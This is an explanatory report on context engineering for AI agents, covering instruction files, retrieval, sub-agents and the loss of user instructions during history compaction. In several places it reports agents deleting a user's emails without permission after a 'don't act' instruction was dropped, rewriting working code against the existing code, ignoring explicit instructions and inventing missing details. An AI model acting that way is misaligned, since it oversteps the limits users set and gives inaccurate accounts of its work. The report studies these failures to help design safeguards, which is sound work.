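Examples can help in the same way. Yen and colleagues tested whether models could learn a pattern from many observations, such as a chess player's style from past games. Strong models sometimes improved as the number of examples grew, then got worse as the input became very long. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro used a large block of labeled examples to classify new items and still scored 98 on inputs of up to a million tokens, although its retrieval score fell sharply over the same range.

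Repeating information can make a model more accurate even though it lengthens the input. When Laban and Hayashi's simulated user restated all the earlier details in every message, GPT-4o's average rose from 59.1% to 65.3%. A team shortening its agent's context should therefore check what it is removing. It may prevent a mistake by cutting last year's policy but cause one by cutting a customer's repeated request.

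## How do designers decide what the model sees?

Extra text can help a model or mislead it, so the designers of a harness must decide what goes into each context. Some parts, such as the shop's instructions and the descriptions of its tools, are in the context before the customer writes anything. The agent collects other parts as it works.

### Standing instructions

The system prompt holds the product's standing instructions and stays in the context for the whole run. Anthropic advises starting with the shortest prompt that fully describes the desired behavior, testing it with the best available model, and then adding instructions to fix the failures that turn up. It also prefers a few varied examples to a long list of special cases. One sample conversation with a customer who wants both a return and an exchange might guide the refund agent better than ten rules about combining requests.

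Strict if-then rules fail when a customer does something the designer didn't expect, while vague advice leaves the model to guess. Anthropic's guide gives no measurements of this, but one badly chosen line in a prompt can do harm, as the instruction to write less did in Claude Code. A team can look for such lines by removing one line of its prompt at a time and rerunning its tests.

### Project instruction files

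Coding agents also load the project's instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It might explain how to run the tests and which coding conventions to follow. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found such a file in the main folder of 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active projects. Developers hope the file will save the agent from working out the same facts in every session.

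*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2026) tested whether the instruction files raise agents' success rates. The four agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with the open model Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each tried 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 138 new tasks (CtxBench) from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. The table compares runs with and without a file, averaged over the four agents.

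| Tasks | Author of the file | Change in success | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | A model | −0.5 points (p = 0.87) | +20% |
| CtxBench | A model | −2 points (p = 0.37) | +23% |
| CtxBench | The developers | +2.4 points (p = 0.21) | +19% |

All three changes in success could easily be due to chance. The developers' files did better than the model-written ones (p = 0.038), but Holm's correction for the study's four comparisons would raise that p-value to 0.15. The abstract of an earlier version of *Evaluating AGENTS.md* made the stronger claim that the files tend to reduce success, and people still repeat it.

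The agents did follow the instructions in the files. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. Many of the files included an overview of the project, but the overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models, using 17 tasks and 288 graded runs. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 53.3% of runs without a context file and 55.6% with one. For Codex with GPT-5.5, the rates were 58.8% and 56.9%. This is weak evidence of no effect, because a test of this size would miss even a 30-point gain more than 40% of the time. Khatri's analysis of the near misses is more informative, finding that the agents failed because they designed a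 feature badly or made a subtle coding error, and that none lacked a fact a context file could have supplied.

The studies found different effects on cost. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that the files cut the median running time by 29% and average output by 20%. The contents of the files may explain part of the difference. In Khatri's study, one project's file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that file, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner, though on only five tasks. Instructions to run more tests raise the cost, but a project's maintainers may want those tests even if the success rate stays the same.

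An instruction file can also go out of date. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the file specified one convention and the existing code used another. Over 160 runs, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

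Xu and Wu attribute this to how the harness delivers the two sources. The file enters the context as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to give less authority so that a malicious web page can't take control of an agent. Adding one sentence that told the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicted with the documentation raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. However, Xu and Wu tested only outdated files. If a team has just adopted a new convention and hasn't converted its old code yet, the same sentence could make the agent copy the old style.

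Models don't follow every written rule either. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a system called ContextCov, which turns the rules in an instruction file into automatic checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% with the same rules in the prompt alone. The shop should therefore enforce its $100 refund limit in the refund tool as well as state it in the instructions.

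### Tool descriptions

Every tool adds a name, a description and a list of inputs to the context, whether or not the agent uses it. Barbaste and colleagues studied the source code of eleven agents and found that the number of tools ranged from a single command-line tool to more than 100. An extra tool can save the agent several steps, but it takes up space in the context and gives the model another chance to choose the wrong tool. Several harnesses now load some descriptions only when the model searches for them.

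Barbaste and colleagues describe these designs without testing them. Mini-SWE-Agent, which has only the command-line tool, has reported scores on SWE-bench Verified in the same range as those of far larger harnesses. A coding agent can apparently manage with very few tools, although the scores come from different models and test runs. A refund agent is different because a small set of specific tools also limits what it can do to the shop's accounts.

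### Documents fetched in advance or on demand

When a company has too many documents to include them all, the harness needs a way to find the right ones. One method prepares an index in advance. Software splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers called an embedding. It converts the question in the same way and retrieves the passages most similar to it, typically measured by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

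- similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Embeddings can match a customer's "turned up in bits" to a policy on "damage in transit", even though they share only the word "in". But an index can be out of date, and splitting a document can separate a rule from its exceptions.

The other method lets the agent search as it works. The agent lists files, looks for exact words with a program such as grep, and opens whatever seems relevant. Anthropic calls this "just in time" retrieval. The agent always searches the current documents and can use what it finds to decide where to look next. But searching takes time, and the agent may look for the wrong word or stop too soon. Claude Code combines the two methods by loading CLAUDE.md at the start and searching for everything else.

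None of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied uses embeddings to find code. Most rely on text search and file names. Aider also builds a ranked map of the functions and classes in a project. Barbaste and colleagues suggest that code changes too often for embeddings to stay current, and that names and file paths already make it easy to search. Their study can't show that developers made the right choice, because it only records what they chose. The sample leaves out Cursor, a code editor that does use an index.

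Direct comparisons give mixed results:

- *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) used 116 questions about past conversations. When search results went straight into the context, grep beat embeddings with every pairing of model and harness.
- *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) trained small models to locate code. Embedding search was better at finding the right files and needed fewer steps, but on one benchmark a model with grep was better at finding the exact function.
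- Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, tested four models on questions about whole projects. Agents with an index answered 65.2% correctly, against 46.2% for agents that explored with search commands, and each correct answer cost less than half as much.

The last experiment changed two things at once, so its result may not contradict the practice of all eleven coding agents. Besides using a different search method, the exploring agent handed the search to a separate agent, which returned only a short result. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues traced 41.8% of the exploring agent's failures to that hand-off. Those failures covered about 22% of all the questions, more than the 19-point gap between the two designs, so the hand-off may have done more harm than the search method. The questions also required no code changes,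 so an index couldn't become outdated during the task.

The refund agent may need both embeddings, which suit complaints in a customer's own words, and exact search, which suits order numbers. Before looking at the agent's final answers, the shop can measure how often each method finds the right rule.

### Notes the agent writes for itself

An agent can save notes in a file outside the context and read them back later. When Claude played Pokémon, it kept counts and maps over thousands of steps and used them to continue after its context was reset. A refund agent could note that the customer wants whichever option saves more money, so that it can still use this preference late in a long conversation.

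Some notes last beyond one session, so a mistake in them can affect every later task. The agents in Barbaste and colleagues' study handle this risk in different ways. In Codex, a background agent extracts facts from recent sessions and merges them into the stored notes without human approval. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, puts proposed additions in an inbox for the user to review. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, limits its two memory files to 2,200 and 1,375 characters, which leaves less room for both errors and useful facts.

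### LOCA-bench: the same task in a larger environment

LOCA-bench tests notes and several other methods on agents that have to gather information for themselves. Zeng and colleagues adapted 15 office tasks and built local copies of services such as email, an online calendar and a course website. In one task, the agent has to find the dates of all final exams in course announcements and emails, then enter them in a spreadsheet.

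The instructions stay the same while a program enlarges the environment by adding courses, messages and irrelevant material. To measure the environment's size, the researchers run scripted tool calls that retrieve everything the agent would need to read, then count the tokens. They use seven sizes from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with five random versions of each task, so each model takes 75 tests at each size. A model passes a test only if the final state of the environment is correct.

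| Model | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

The traces show several kinds of failure. One agent read the first 100 products in a shop that had more than 200, found no match and stopped. Another changed a spreadsheet's column names despite instructions not to. A third read a measurement correctly as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46. Beyond about 96,000 tokens, most models stopped making more tool calls even though there was more to read.

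Some of the decline at the largest sizes comes from lost text, because the harness dropped the oldest material when a run exceeded the model's window, which is 130,000 tokens for DeepSeek and 200,000 for Claude. Gemini's score also fell sharply, even though its window holds about a million tokens. The larger environments also contain more work, which gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. LOCA-bench therefore measures the combined effect of a longer context and a longer task.

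Zeng and colleagues then tried six remedies at 128,000 tokens. Three are forms of context editing, which removes or shortens old material once the context passes a set length. The fourth shows the model how much space is left after each tool call. The fifth is a memory tool that lets the model save and reread notes. The sixth is programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a short program that calls the tools, and only the program's final output enters the context. For example, a program can go through every page of a product list and return just the five items that match.

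| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 21.3% | 38.7% |
| Delete old tool results | 12.0% | 24.0% | 40.0% |
| Delete old reasoning | 12.0% | 28.0% | 37.3% |
| Summarize the history | 13.3% | 24.0% | 36.0% |
| Report remaining space | 4.0% | 33.3% | 41.3% |
| Memory tool | 8.0% | 30.7% | 44.0% |
| Programmatic tool calling | 24.0% | 30.7% | 49.3% |

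Many of these differences are tiny. Deleting old tool results gave GPT-5.2 only one more success in 75 tests. The evidence for programmatic tool calling is stronger, because the method helped every model. It raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 34.0% to 40.0%, or to 49.3% with Anthropic's own version. The memory tool helped Gemini and GPT-5.2 but not DeepSeek, so a model has to be good at taking notes to benefit from them.

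Even the best method for each model recovered only about a fifth to a third of the success the model had lost between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may lose less to begin with.

### Several agents or one continuous context?

A main agent can hand part of its work to a sub-agent, which has its own context. Anthropic says a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The main agent never has to process the sub-agent's dead ends. Nine of the eleven coding agents support sub-agents in some form. Many sub-agents start with an empty history, but Codex can also pass on the full conversation or only the latest turns.

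*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains when splitting a task between agents should work. It draws each step as a point, with an arrow to every later step that depends on it. An arrow is a "bridge" if removing it would split the diagram in two. A second agent can take over at a bridge with only one result passed to it.

Splitting a task between agents can greatly reduce the number of tokens processed, because an agent processes its whole history again at every step. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, a single agent processes about 5 million tokens of history (1,000 × (100 × 99)/2). Two agents with 50 steps each process about 2.5 million, including the one result that the second agent needs from the first. This calculation assumes that someone knows where to split the task before it starts.

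Yuan and colleagues compared a single agent with three existing multi-agent methods and their own, SAIGE, which is designed to predict the bridges. All used the Codex harness. The scores below are for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | One agent | Three existing methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 76.7 | 67.5–71.5 | 75.5 |
| NL2Repo | Writing a whole software project | 48.7 | 41.0–47.4 | 49.2 |
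| Deep Research Bench II | Research reports | 51.5 | 48.4–54.4 | 55.2 |
| AgentIF-OneDay | Everyday office tasks | 53.6 | 52.7–65.9 | 71.8 |

The pattern was similar with GPT-5.6 Luna, except that the single agent also beat SAIGE on both software benchmarks. In software work, a later step often depends on many earlier ones, and a summary may omit a detail that step needs. Research is easier to divide among agents, since one can look up prices while another reads regulations.

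Supporters of a single context can object that several agents often do better because they do more work. On the research benchmark, the multi-agent methods wrote about three times as many tokens as the single agent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave both designs the same budget of reasoning tokens on questions that require combining several facts. With three families of models, the single agent did as well or better unless its use of the context was seriously impaired. A company that cares only about the final report may still be happy to pay for the extra work.

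Delegation also fails when the main agent gives poor instructions. In LOCA-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 26.7% with Anthropic's agent software, which offers sub-agents, and 34.0% with a simple loop. In some runs, the model launched many sub-agents without the tools they needed, then had to do the work itself and later invented some of the missing details.

For a refund conversation, one continuous context is the safer default because the right action depends on what the customer said earlier. The shop could still use a sub-agent to search a large policy library, as long as the sub-agent returns the exact wording of the rule and its exceptions.

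### A budget for 200,000 tokens

Suppose the refund agent's model has a window of 200,000 tokens, and each tool call adds 3,000 tokens, including its result and the messages around it. The window would fill up after at most 66 calls.

| Part of the context | At the start | After 50 tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and core policy | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Descriptions of 40 tools | 20,000 | 20,000 |
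| Documents fetched in advance | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| History | 0 | 150,000 |
| Space for the next response | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 90,000 | 240,000 |

The 37th call exceeds the context limit. By the 50th, the full history is 40,000 tokens over, and a harness that drops the oldest history has removed the first 14 calls. Those probably include the original order lookup and the customer's remark about choosing whichever option saves more.

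Leaving out the documents fetched in advance would free exactly 40,000 tokens, but the agent would need extra calls to find the rules. Cutting the tools from 40 to 10 would free 15,000, enough for only five more calls. If a sub-agent made 20 of the 50 calls and returned a summary of 1,500 tokens, the total would fall to 181,500, and the early conversation would still fit. A program that made the same 20 calls and returned 1,500 tokens would save as much, without relying on a second model to select what to report.

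## What is lost when an agent's history is shortened?

When an agent's history outgrows the context window, many harnesses compact it instead of dropping the oldest messages. The shorter version usually contains enough to continue the task, but it can omit instructions that were recorded nowhere else. Two recent studies seem to disagree about how much compaction lowers an agent's success rate.

### How compaction works

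Compaction starts when the length of the history, ℓ(H), reaches a set fraction α of the context window L:

- ℓ(H) ≥ αL

According to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, most harnesses set α at 90–95%. The harness then takes some or all of these steps:

1. Keep some text word for word. This nearly always includes the system prompt, and in some harnesses also the original task or the latest messages.
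2. Prune old tool results. In the version Salle and colleagues tested, the harness keeps the latest 40,000 tokens of results and replaces older ones with a placeholder. The tool's name and inputs stay. This step needs no model call.
3. Summarize the rest. The harness asks the model to describe what it has done, what it is doing and what comes next, then starts a new context with that summary. When the agent's own model writes the summary, engineers call this self-summarization.
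4. Save the full history to a file and give its location in the summary, so that the agent can look up a missing detail.

Products combine these steps differently. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex relies on summarization alone, while Claude Code first tries less resource-intensive measures such as compressing large tool outputs.

The next compaction normally starts from the previous summary, even if the harness has stored the full history, so anything one summary omits is missing from the later ones too. Codex warns its users that several compactions can make the model less accurate. Tirmazi and colleagues use a calculation to explain why the full history isn't normally summarized again. If Claude Fable 5 condensed a history of 800,000 tokens into 100,000, the summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes to write, and few products could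 do that for every message.

### How an instruction disappears

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix order totals that are sometimes a cent off. The developer adds "do not touch the billing code", because a colleague is rewriting it. The agent reads 30 files, corrects a rounding function in the shopping cart and runs the tests. Two billing tests still fail. The history then reaches the threshold, and the model writes this summary:

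- Goal: make order totals round correctly.
- Done: corrected the rounding function in the cart.
- Remaining: two billing tests still fail.
- Next: find the cause and fix it.

Every line of the summary is true, and the agent can continue working from it. But the summary omits the developer's instruction not to edit the billing code, and editing that code is the obvious next step. The agent could have rediscovered the cart repair by looking at the changed files if the summary had left it out, whereas no file records the instruction.

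A summary can also change an instruction. Chen and colleagues at Princeton, who built the compaction system Slipstream, describe an agent that had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. In the summary, this became an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the program. About 90% of the compaction failures in their tests came from missing information, so this kind of error was less common.

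### How often do instructions survive?

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied what it calls side constraints, instructions about how to do a task that leave its goal unchanged. The first experiment was based on an incident in February 2026, when an agent deleted emails belonging to Meta's AI alignment director, who had told it to confirm before acting. The researchers asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, and added "don't act until I tell you to". They compacted its history at 100,000 tokens, then sent a message such as "continue".

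In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before its history was compacted, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30. The instruction was missing from 75 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 in which the instruction survived (8%). These percentages are rough because the experiment used only 20 random seeds, each with five versions of the follow-up message.

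The researchers then tested compaction more widely by adding 15 different constraints to long chats, tool-use sessions and research sessions. On average, only 17% of the constraints remained after compaction. Two methods that don't write summaries lost almost all of them. One keeps only the last five turns, and the other deletes less informative tokens. For GPT-5.4-mini, the one proprietary model, the share that remained ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the kind of history.

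Salle and colleagues found that constraints survived much more often in real coding sessions. In 44 sessions between people and Claude Code, they identified 269 constraints that still applied when compaction happened. The next summary kept 81% of them, or about 75% according to a second model judge. The summaries omitted only 6.2% of requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of limits on what to change, such as the instruction about the billing code.

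Differences between the tests probably explain part of the gap between 17% and 81%. Wang and colleagues made their long chats by joining an average of 128 separate conversations, and they usually put the constraint in the first message. A summarizer could reasonably assume that such an old remark no longer mattered. In the real coding sessions, more than a third of the constraints described the product that the agent was building, so a summary of the work would naturally include them. But artificial histories can't explain the whole gap, because when Wang and colleagues used 126 constraints from real software issues, no method kept more than 28.6% of them. Their summarizers, mostly small or medium-sized open models, may also have done worse than the models in Claude Code.

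Asking a model to keep constraints in its summaries helps only partly. Salle and colleagues asked models to include "constraints, or preferences that should persist" when summarizing their work on ProgramBench. In this set of tasks, an agent rebuilds a program from scratch under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. The average varied widely between models, with 2.73 rules omitted by GPT-5.3-Codex, 1.76 by GPT-5.4 and 0.51 by Claude Opus 4.6.

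### Do agents break the rules they lose?

An agent may still follow a rule that its summary omits. On ProgramBench, Salle and colleagues counted the rules agents broke between each summary and the next. Agents broke 0.6% of the rules that a summary had omitted and 0.3% of those it had kept. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33), since there were only 26 violations, all of the ban on using the internet. In the real coding sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 omitted rules that came up again and 26 of the 137 that the summaries had kept, a difference that could also be due to chance (p = 0.28).

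Compaction also can't have caused every violation. Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 ProgramBench runs, and in 10 of them the first violation came before any compaction.

The inbox experiment shows a much larger effect, probably because deleting emails was the natural next step in that task. An agent rebuilding a program has many things to do that don't involve the internet. The risk from a lost instruction therefore depends on what the agent is likely to do next. For the refund agent, losing "write to me in Spanish" would cause an error in the next message, and losing "don't refund my card until I've checked the amount" could cause one in the next tool call.

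### Two studies of task success

Salle and colleagues also measured whether compaction makes agents worse at their tasks. They used the same harness throughout (OpenCode, an open-source coding agent) and varied the threshold at which compaction began from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The tasks, which took hours, were reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs and training small language models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same at every threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely produced enough text to trigger compaction, so its results provide little evidence about compaction's effect.

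GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, did worse with early compaction. Its score for reproducing papers was 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. It averaged 28 compactions per run across the benchmarks at the lowest threshold, compared with about two at 260,000. GPT-5.4 held up even in runs with 16 or more compactions. The newer model may write better summaries or may have had more training in continuing from them.

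At the lowest threshold, no method beat self-summarization. Pruning old tool results made little difference on the research papers. Deleting the model's earlier reasoning before it wrote the summary lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but didn't hurt Claude Opus 4.6. Having the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries lowered GPT-5.4's score by the same amount but had no clear effect on Opus. A team that switches to a cheaper summarizer therefore needs to test it with its own model.

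Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much worse results in *CompAct-Bench*. They ran an agent three times on each candidate task and kept only the tasks it solved every time. For each of these 200 tasks, they chose one successful run, stopped it after 25%, 50% or 75% of its actions, and had another model summarize the history. The original agent then continued from the summary. The average success rate across the 12 models that wrote summaries was 56.7%, and the highest was 68.5%, with summaries by Claude Opus 5.

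| | Salle and colleagues | CompAct-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 3 papers, 2 programs, 6 model-training tasks | 79 web searches, 96 software repairs, 25 office tasks |
| Repetitions | 2 runs per task and setting | 3 continuations per summary |
| History when compacted | 160,000–380,000 tokens | 2,300–90,000 tokens on average, depending on task and stage |
| Length of summary | Left to the model | 10% of the history |
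| Original task text | Replaced by the summary | Kept word for word |
| Limit on further work | 6 or 10 hours for the whole task | As many actions as the original run had left |

### Why the results differ

The success rates come from different comparisons. Salle and colleagues compared earlier with later compaction, and different methods with one another. CompAct-Bench compares capped runs after compaction with uncapped runs before it.

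The cap matters because the agent generates new actions instead of repeating the original run's, and it may need more of them. Suppose an agent with its full history usually needs between four and seven actions to finish a repair, and the chosen run needed five. With a cap of five, the agent will sometimes fail even with its full history. The software repairs took about 20 rounds on average, so an agent that resumed after 75% of the run had only about five actions left. More than 90% of the failures on each kind of task happened because the agent ran out of actions.

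A control in which the agent continued from the same point with its full history and the same cap could separate the effect of compaction from that of the cap, but Chen and colleagues don't report one. They argue that ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the failures, because the agent had solved every task three times out of three. But in those earlier runs, it didn't have to match the length of one particular run. The drop from 100% to 56.7% is therefore the combined effect of compaction and the cap.

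Compaction still accounts for some of the failures. Every summarizer had the same cap, but success rates ranged from 46.0% with Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro's summaries to 68.5% with Claude Opus 5's. The confidence intervals for these two results don't overlap, so the quality of the summary must matter.

The summaries were also very short. At the 25% point, the history of a software repair averaged 2,300 tokens, so the model had to summarize it in about 230. No product would compact such a short history. The 10% length target made the summarizers easier to compare, but without it a model might have kept more.

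Salle and colleagues' finding has weaknesses too. Each score for reproducing papers comes from three papers with two runs each, and each score for rebuilding programs from two programs. Tests this small could miss a substantial loss, so the threshold may still have an effect. The scores also leave out runs that produced no valid submission. Such runs were common on the programming and model-training tasks, although no compaction method consistently had more of them.

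### Progress in files and progress in the history

Both studies found that compaction does less harm when an agent's progress exists outside its history. CompAct-Bench also restarted the agent from the same point with neither the history nor a summary. The agent could still see all its code changes when repairing software, but had only the question when searching the web. The table shows success rates under the same cap, and the figures for summaries are averages over the 12 models.

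| | Stopped at 25% | Stopped at 50% | Stopped at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, no summary | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Web search, with summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
| Software repair, no summary | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Software repair, with summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |

A summary raised the success rate on searches by about 27 percentage points at every stage. Success still fell as the searches went on, because the agent had more findings to lose and fewer actions left to find them again. Repairs, however, became easier to resume as they went on, because by the 75% point the agent had usually edited the code already, and many successful runs needed only one or two more actions.

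Early in a repair, the summaries didn't help on average. The agent had read only a few files by then and could read them again. Some summaries may have misled it, but the difference of 2.7 points is too small to show this.

In Salle and colleagues' tasks, too, the agents' work stayed on disk and the goal didn't change, so the researchers call current benchmarks "compaction-friendly". An agent can lose rules and still keep the same score because it can recover its work from the files, and most of the score measures that work.

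A refund conversation is closer to a web search because what the customer has asked for, ruled out or agreed to may exist only in the messages, even though the shop's database contains the orders and refunds. Salle and colleagues' reassuring result for million-token models is therefore weak evidence that a customer service agent can safely compact its history.

Compaction can also help an agent by clearing away a failed search. In one CompAct-Bench task, the agent had made 145 rounds of searches for a literary critic whom an academic had called a gift to the world. It had considered about 50 people and overlooked two results pointing to the novelist Chinua Achebe. GPT-5.6 Sol noticed both while writing the summary, and in one continuation the agent confirmed the answer in three actions. The original run had needed 49 more.

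### Letting the model choose when to compact

Shortening an agent's history at a fixed threshold can interrupt the agent in the middle of a calculation. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called *SelfCompact*, in which the harness regularly prompts the model to decide whether to shorten its history. A short list of conditions guides the decision. The model should do so when it has finished part of the task or is close to an answer, and wait when it is in the middle of a derivation or stuck. It has to quote evidence from its own work for each condition.

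On competition mathematics, the method beat compaction at fixed intervals in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, with roughly the same number of tokens. Average gains for the four Qwen models ranged from 1.5 to 7.2 points. The paper also reports gains of up to 18.1 points over no compaction, but much of that larger gain could come from the extra tokens, because the method used up to 93,000 per question and the runs without compaction used 16,000.

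Li and colleagues found that when the answer of one of the Qwen models switched between right and wrong after a scheduled compaction, 40% of the switches were from right to wrong. Skipping compaction whenever the current answer was right would have raised the model's accuracy from 41.4% to 52.9%. A real harness doesn't have access to the correct answers, so this increase measures how much accuracy could improve with better timing.

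On one web search benchmark, three other open models scored 5.3 to 9.2 points higher than they did without compaction. Across the search tests, the cost per question was 30–70% lower. The models needed the short list of conditions, because when the researchers gave them a compaction tool without the list, some used the tool at bad moments and others hardly used it.

Better timing could stop a support agent from compacting its history halfway through a refund calculation. Li and colleagues measured correct answers and cost, but not whether compaction preserved user instructions, so a product would still need another way to protect those instructions.

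### Checking a summary before using it

Once an agent has switched to a summary of its history, its next steps can't show what the summary left out. For example, if the summary omits a ban on editing billing code, an agent that edits the code is acting consistently with everything in its context. Slipstream avoids this problem by writing the summary in the background while the agent continues with its full history. A judge then checks that the summary supports the same plan as the agent's latest steps and includes the facts those steps relied on. If something is missing, the harness repairs the summary before the agent uses it.

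Chen and colleagues tested Slipstream with Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B, each at three thresholds per benchmark. Success was 2.6 to 8.8 points higher than with ordinary compaction on SWE-bench Verified, and 1.3 to 4.6 points higher on web searches. With Qwen3.5-9B on SWE-bench Verified, background compaction without the judge saved time but barely changed the success rate, so the gain came from having the judge check the summaries. Smaller judges worked nearly as well.

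The software tests compacted the history at only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, far earlier than most products would, and neither model is among the strongest. The method can also miss lost instructions, because the judge evaluates only two to four steps of further work on average. If the agent doesn't come near the billing code during those steps, the judge has little evidence that the instruction is missing. In the researchers' tests, nearly all detectable errors showed up within six steps, but a forgotten prohibition might not matter until hours later.

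*Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (VG and PS, 2026), which found in its own comparison that compaction helped on long coding sessions, describes a simpler check. The software compares the file paths, identifiers, error messages and numbers in a summary with the original text, removes any that the model invented, and discards a background summary that fails the check. This would catch a wrong refund amount, but it can't detect a missing sentence made up of ordinary words.

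### What no summary can do

Tirmazi and colleagues proved a lower limit on how short a summary can be. They compare compaction to a problem in which Alice has the full history and sends Bob one message. Bob then receives a question and has to answer it from the message alone. Alice doesn't know the question when she writes, just as a model writes a summary without knowing what the customer will ask next.

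Under the theorem, the shortest summary that can answer a given set of questions within a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that would work for Alice and Bob. Mathematicians call this length the problem's one-way communication complexity. They have already calculated it for many kinds of question, and those results also apply to compaction.

One such result concerns lists. Suppose an agent has processed refunds for N orders out of U possible order numbers and must later be able to say, without error, whether any given order was among them. Its summary must contain at least this many bits:

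- log₂(U choose N) ≥ N log₂(U/N)

If 1,000 of a million possible orders were refunded, recording which ones takes at least about 10,000 bits. Writing out the 1,000 order numbers takes about 20,000 bits, at 20 bits each. Even a perfect summary could therefore save no more than about half the space, and a few sentences about the refunds can't reliably identify which orders were refunded.

The researchers also proved that rewriting a history can take less space than selecting entries from it. Suppose an agent has to remember exactly which of 1,024 products a customer has viewed. A list of yes or no for every product takes 1,024 bits. A method that can only keep or delete the original entries, at 10 bits each, needs room for 10,240 bits, because the customer may have viewed every product. Summarization therefore has an advantage over pruning in principle, at least for some questions.

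In practice, a model may not come close to the limit. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that the result would be used only to check whether an item was on the list. Answers based on the result were about as accurate as random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure that stores a set compactly but sometimes wrongly reports that an item is in it, did far better with the same amount of space.

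The theorem concerns the minimum information a summary must contain, not whether a model can write or read such a summary. It covers only one compaction, but the minimum still applies to a long session because later compactions can't recover what an earlier one lost. The minimum doesn't apply to an agent that can look up the answer elsewhere.

### What to store outside the history

A product can avoid much of this loss by keeping important information where compaction can't remove it. For the refund agent, the shop could divide the information like this:

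| Information | Where to keep it |
|---|---|
| The shop's rules and the original request | Text that the harness copies unchanged into every new context |
| Instructions the customer gives later | A separate list, added after each summary |
| Limits that the agent must never exceed | Checks in the tools |
| Orders, amounts and completed refunds | The database |
| Options considered, with the reason for rejecting each | A notes file |
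| The full conversation | A searchable log |

Copying the original request unchanged is the simplest of these measures. In Salle and colleagues' tests, the three ProgramBench rules could be lost only because the summary replaced the message that contained them.

Wang and colleagues tested keeping later instructions in a separate list. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads only the user's messages and records any constraint it finds, and the harness adds the list to the end of each summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the constraints, depending on the kind of history. The researchers then asked another model to choose between an action that respected the constraint and one that broke it. That model chose correctly about 54% of the time with ordinary summaries, little better than chance, and at least 93% of the time with the list. As described, the extractor only adds entries, so a real product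 would also need to remove instructions the customer has withdrawn.

A constraint can fail even when it reaches the model. In the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the user repeated the instruction right after compaction. This is another reason to have the tools themselves require approval for actions that are hard to undo.

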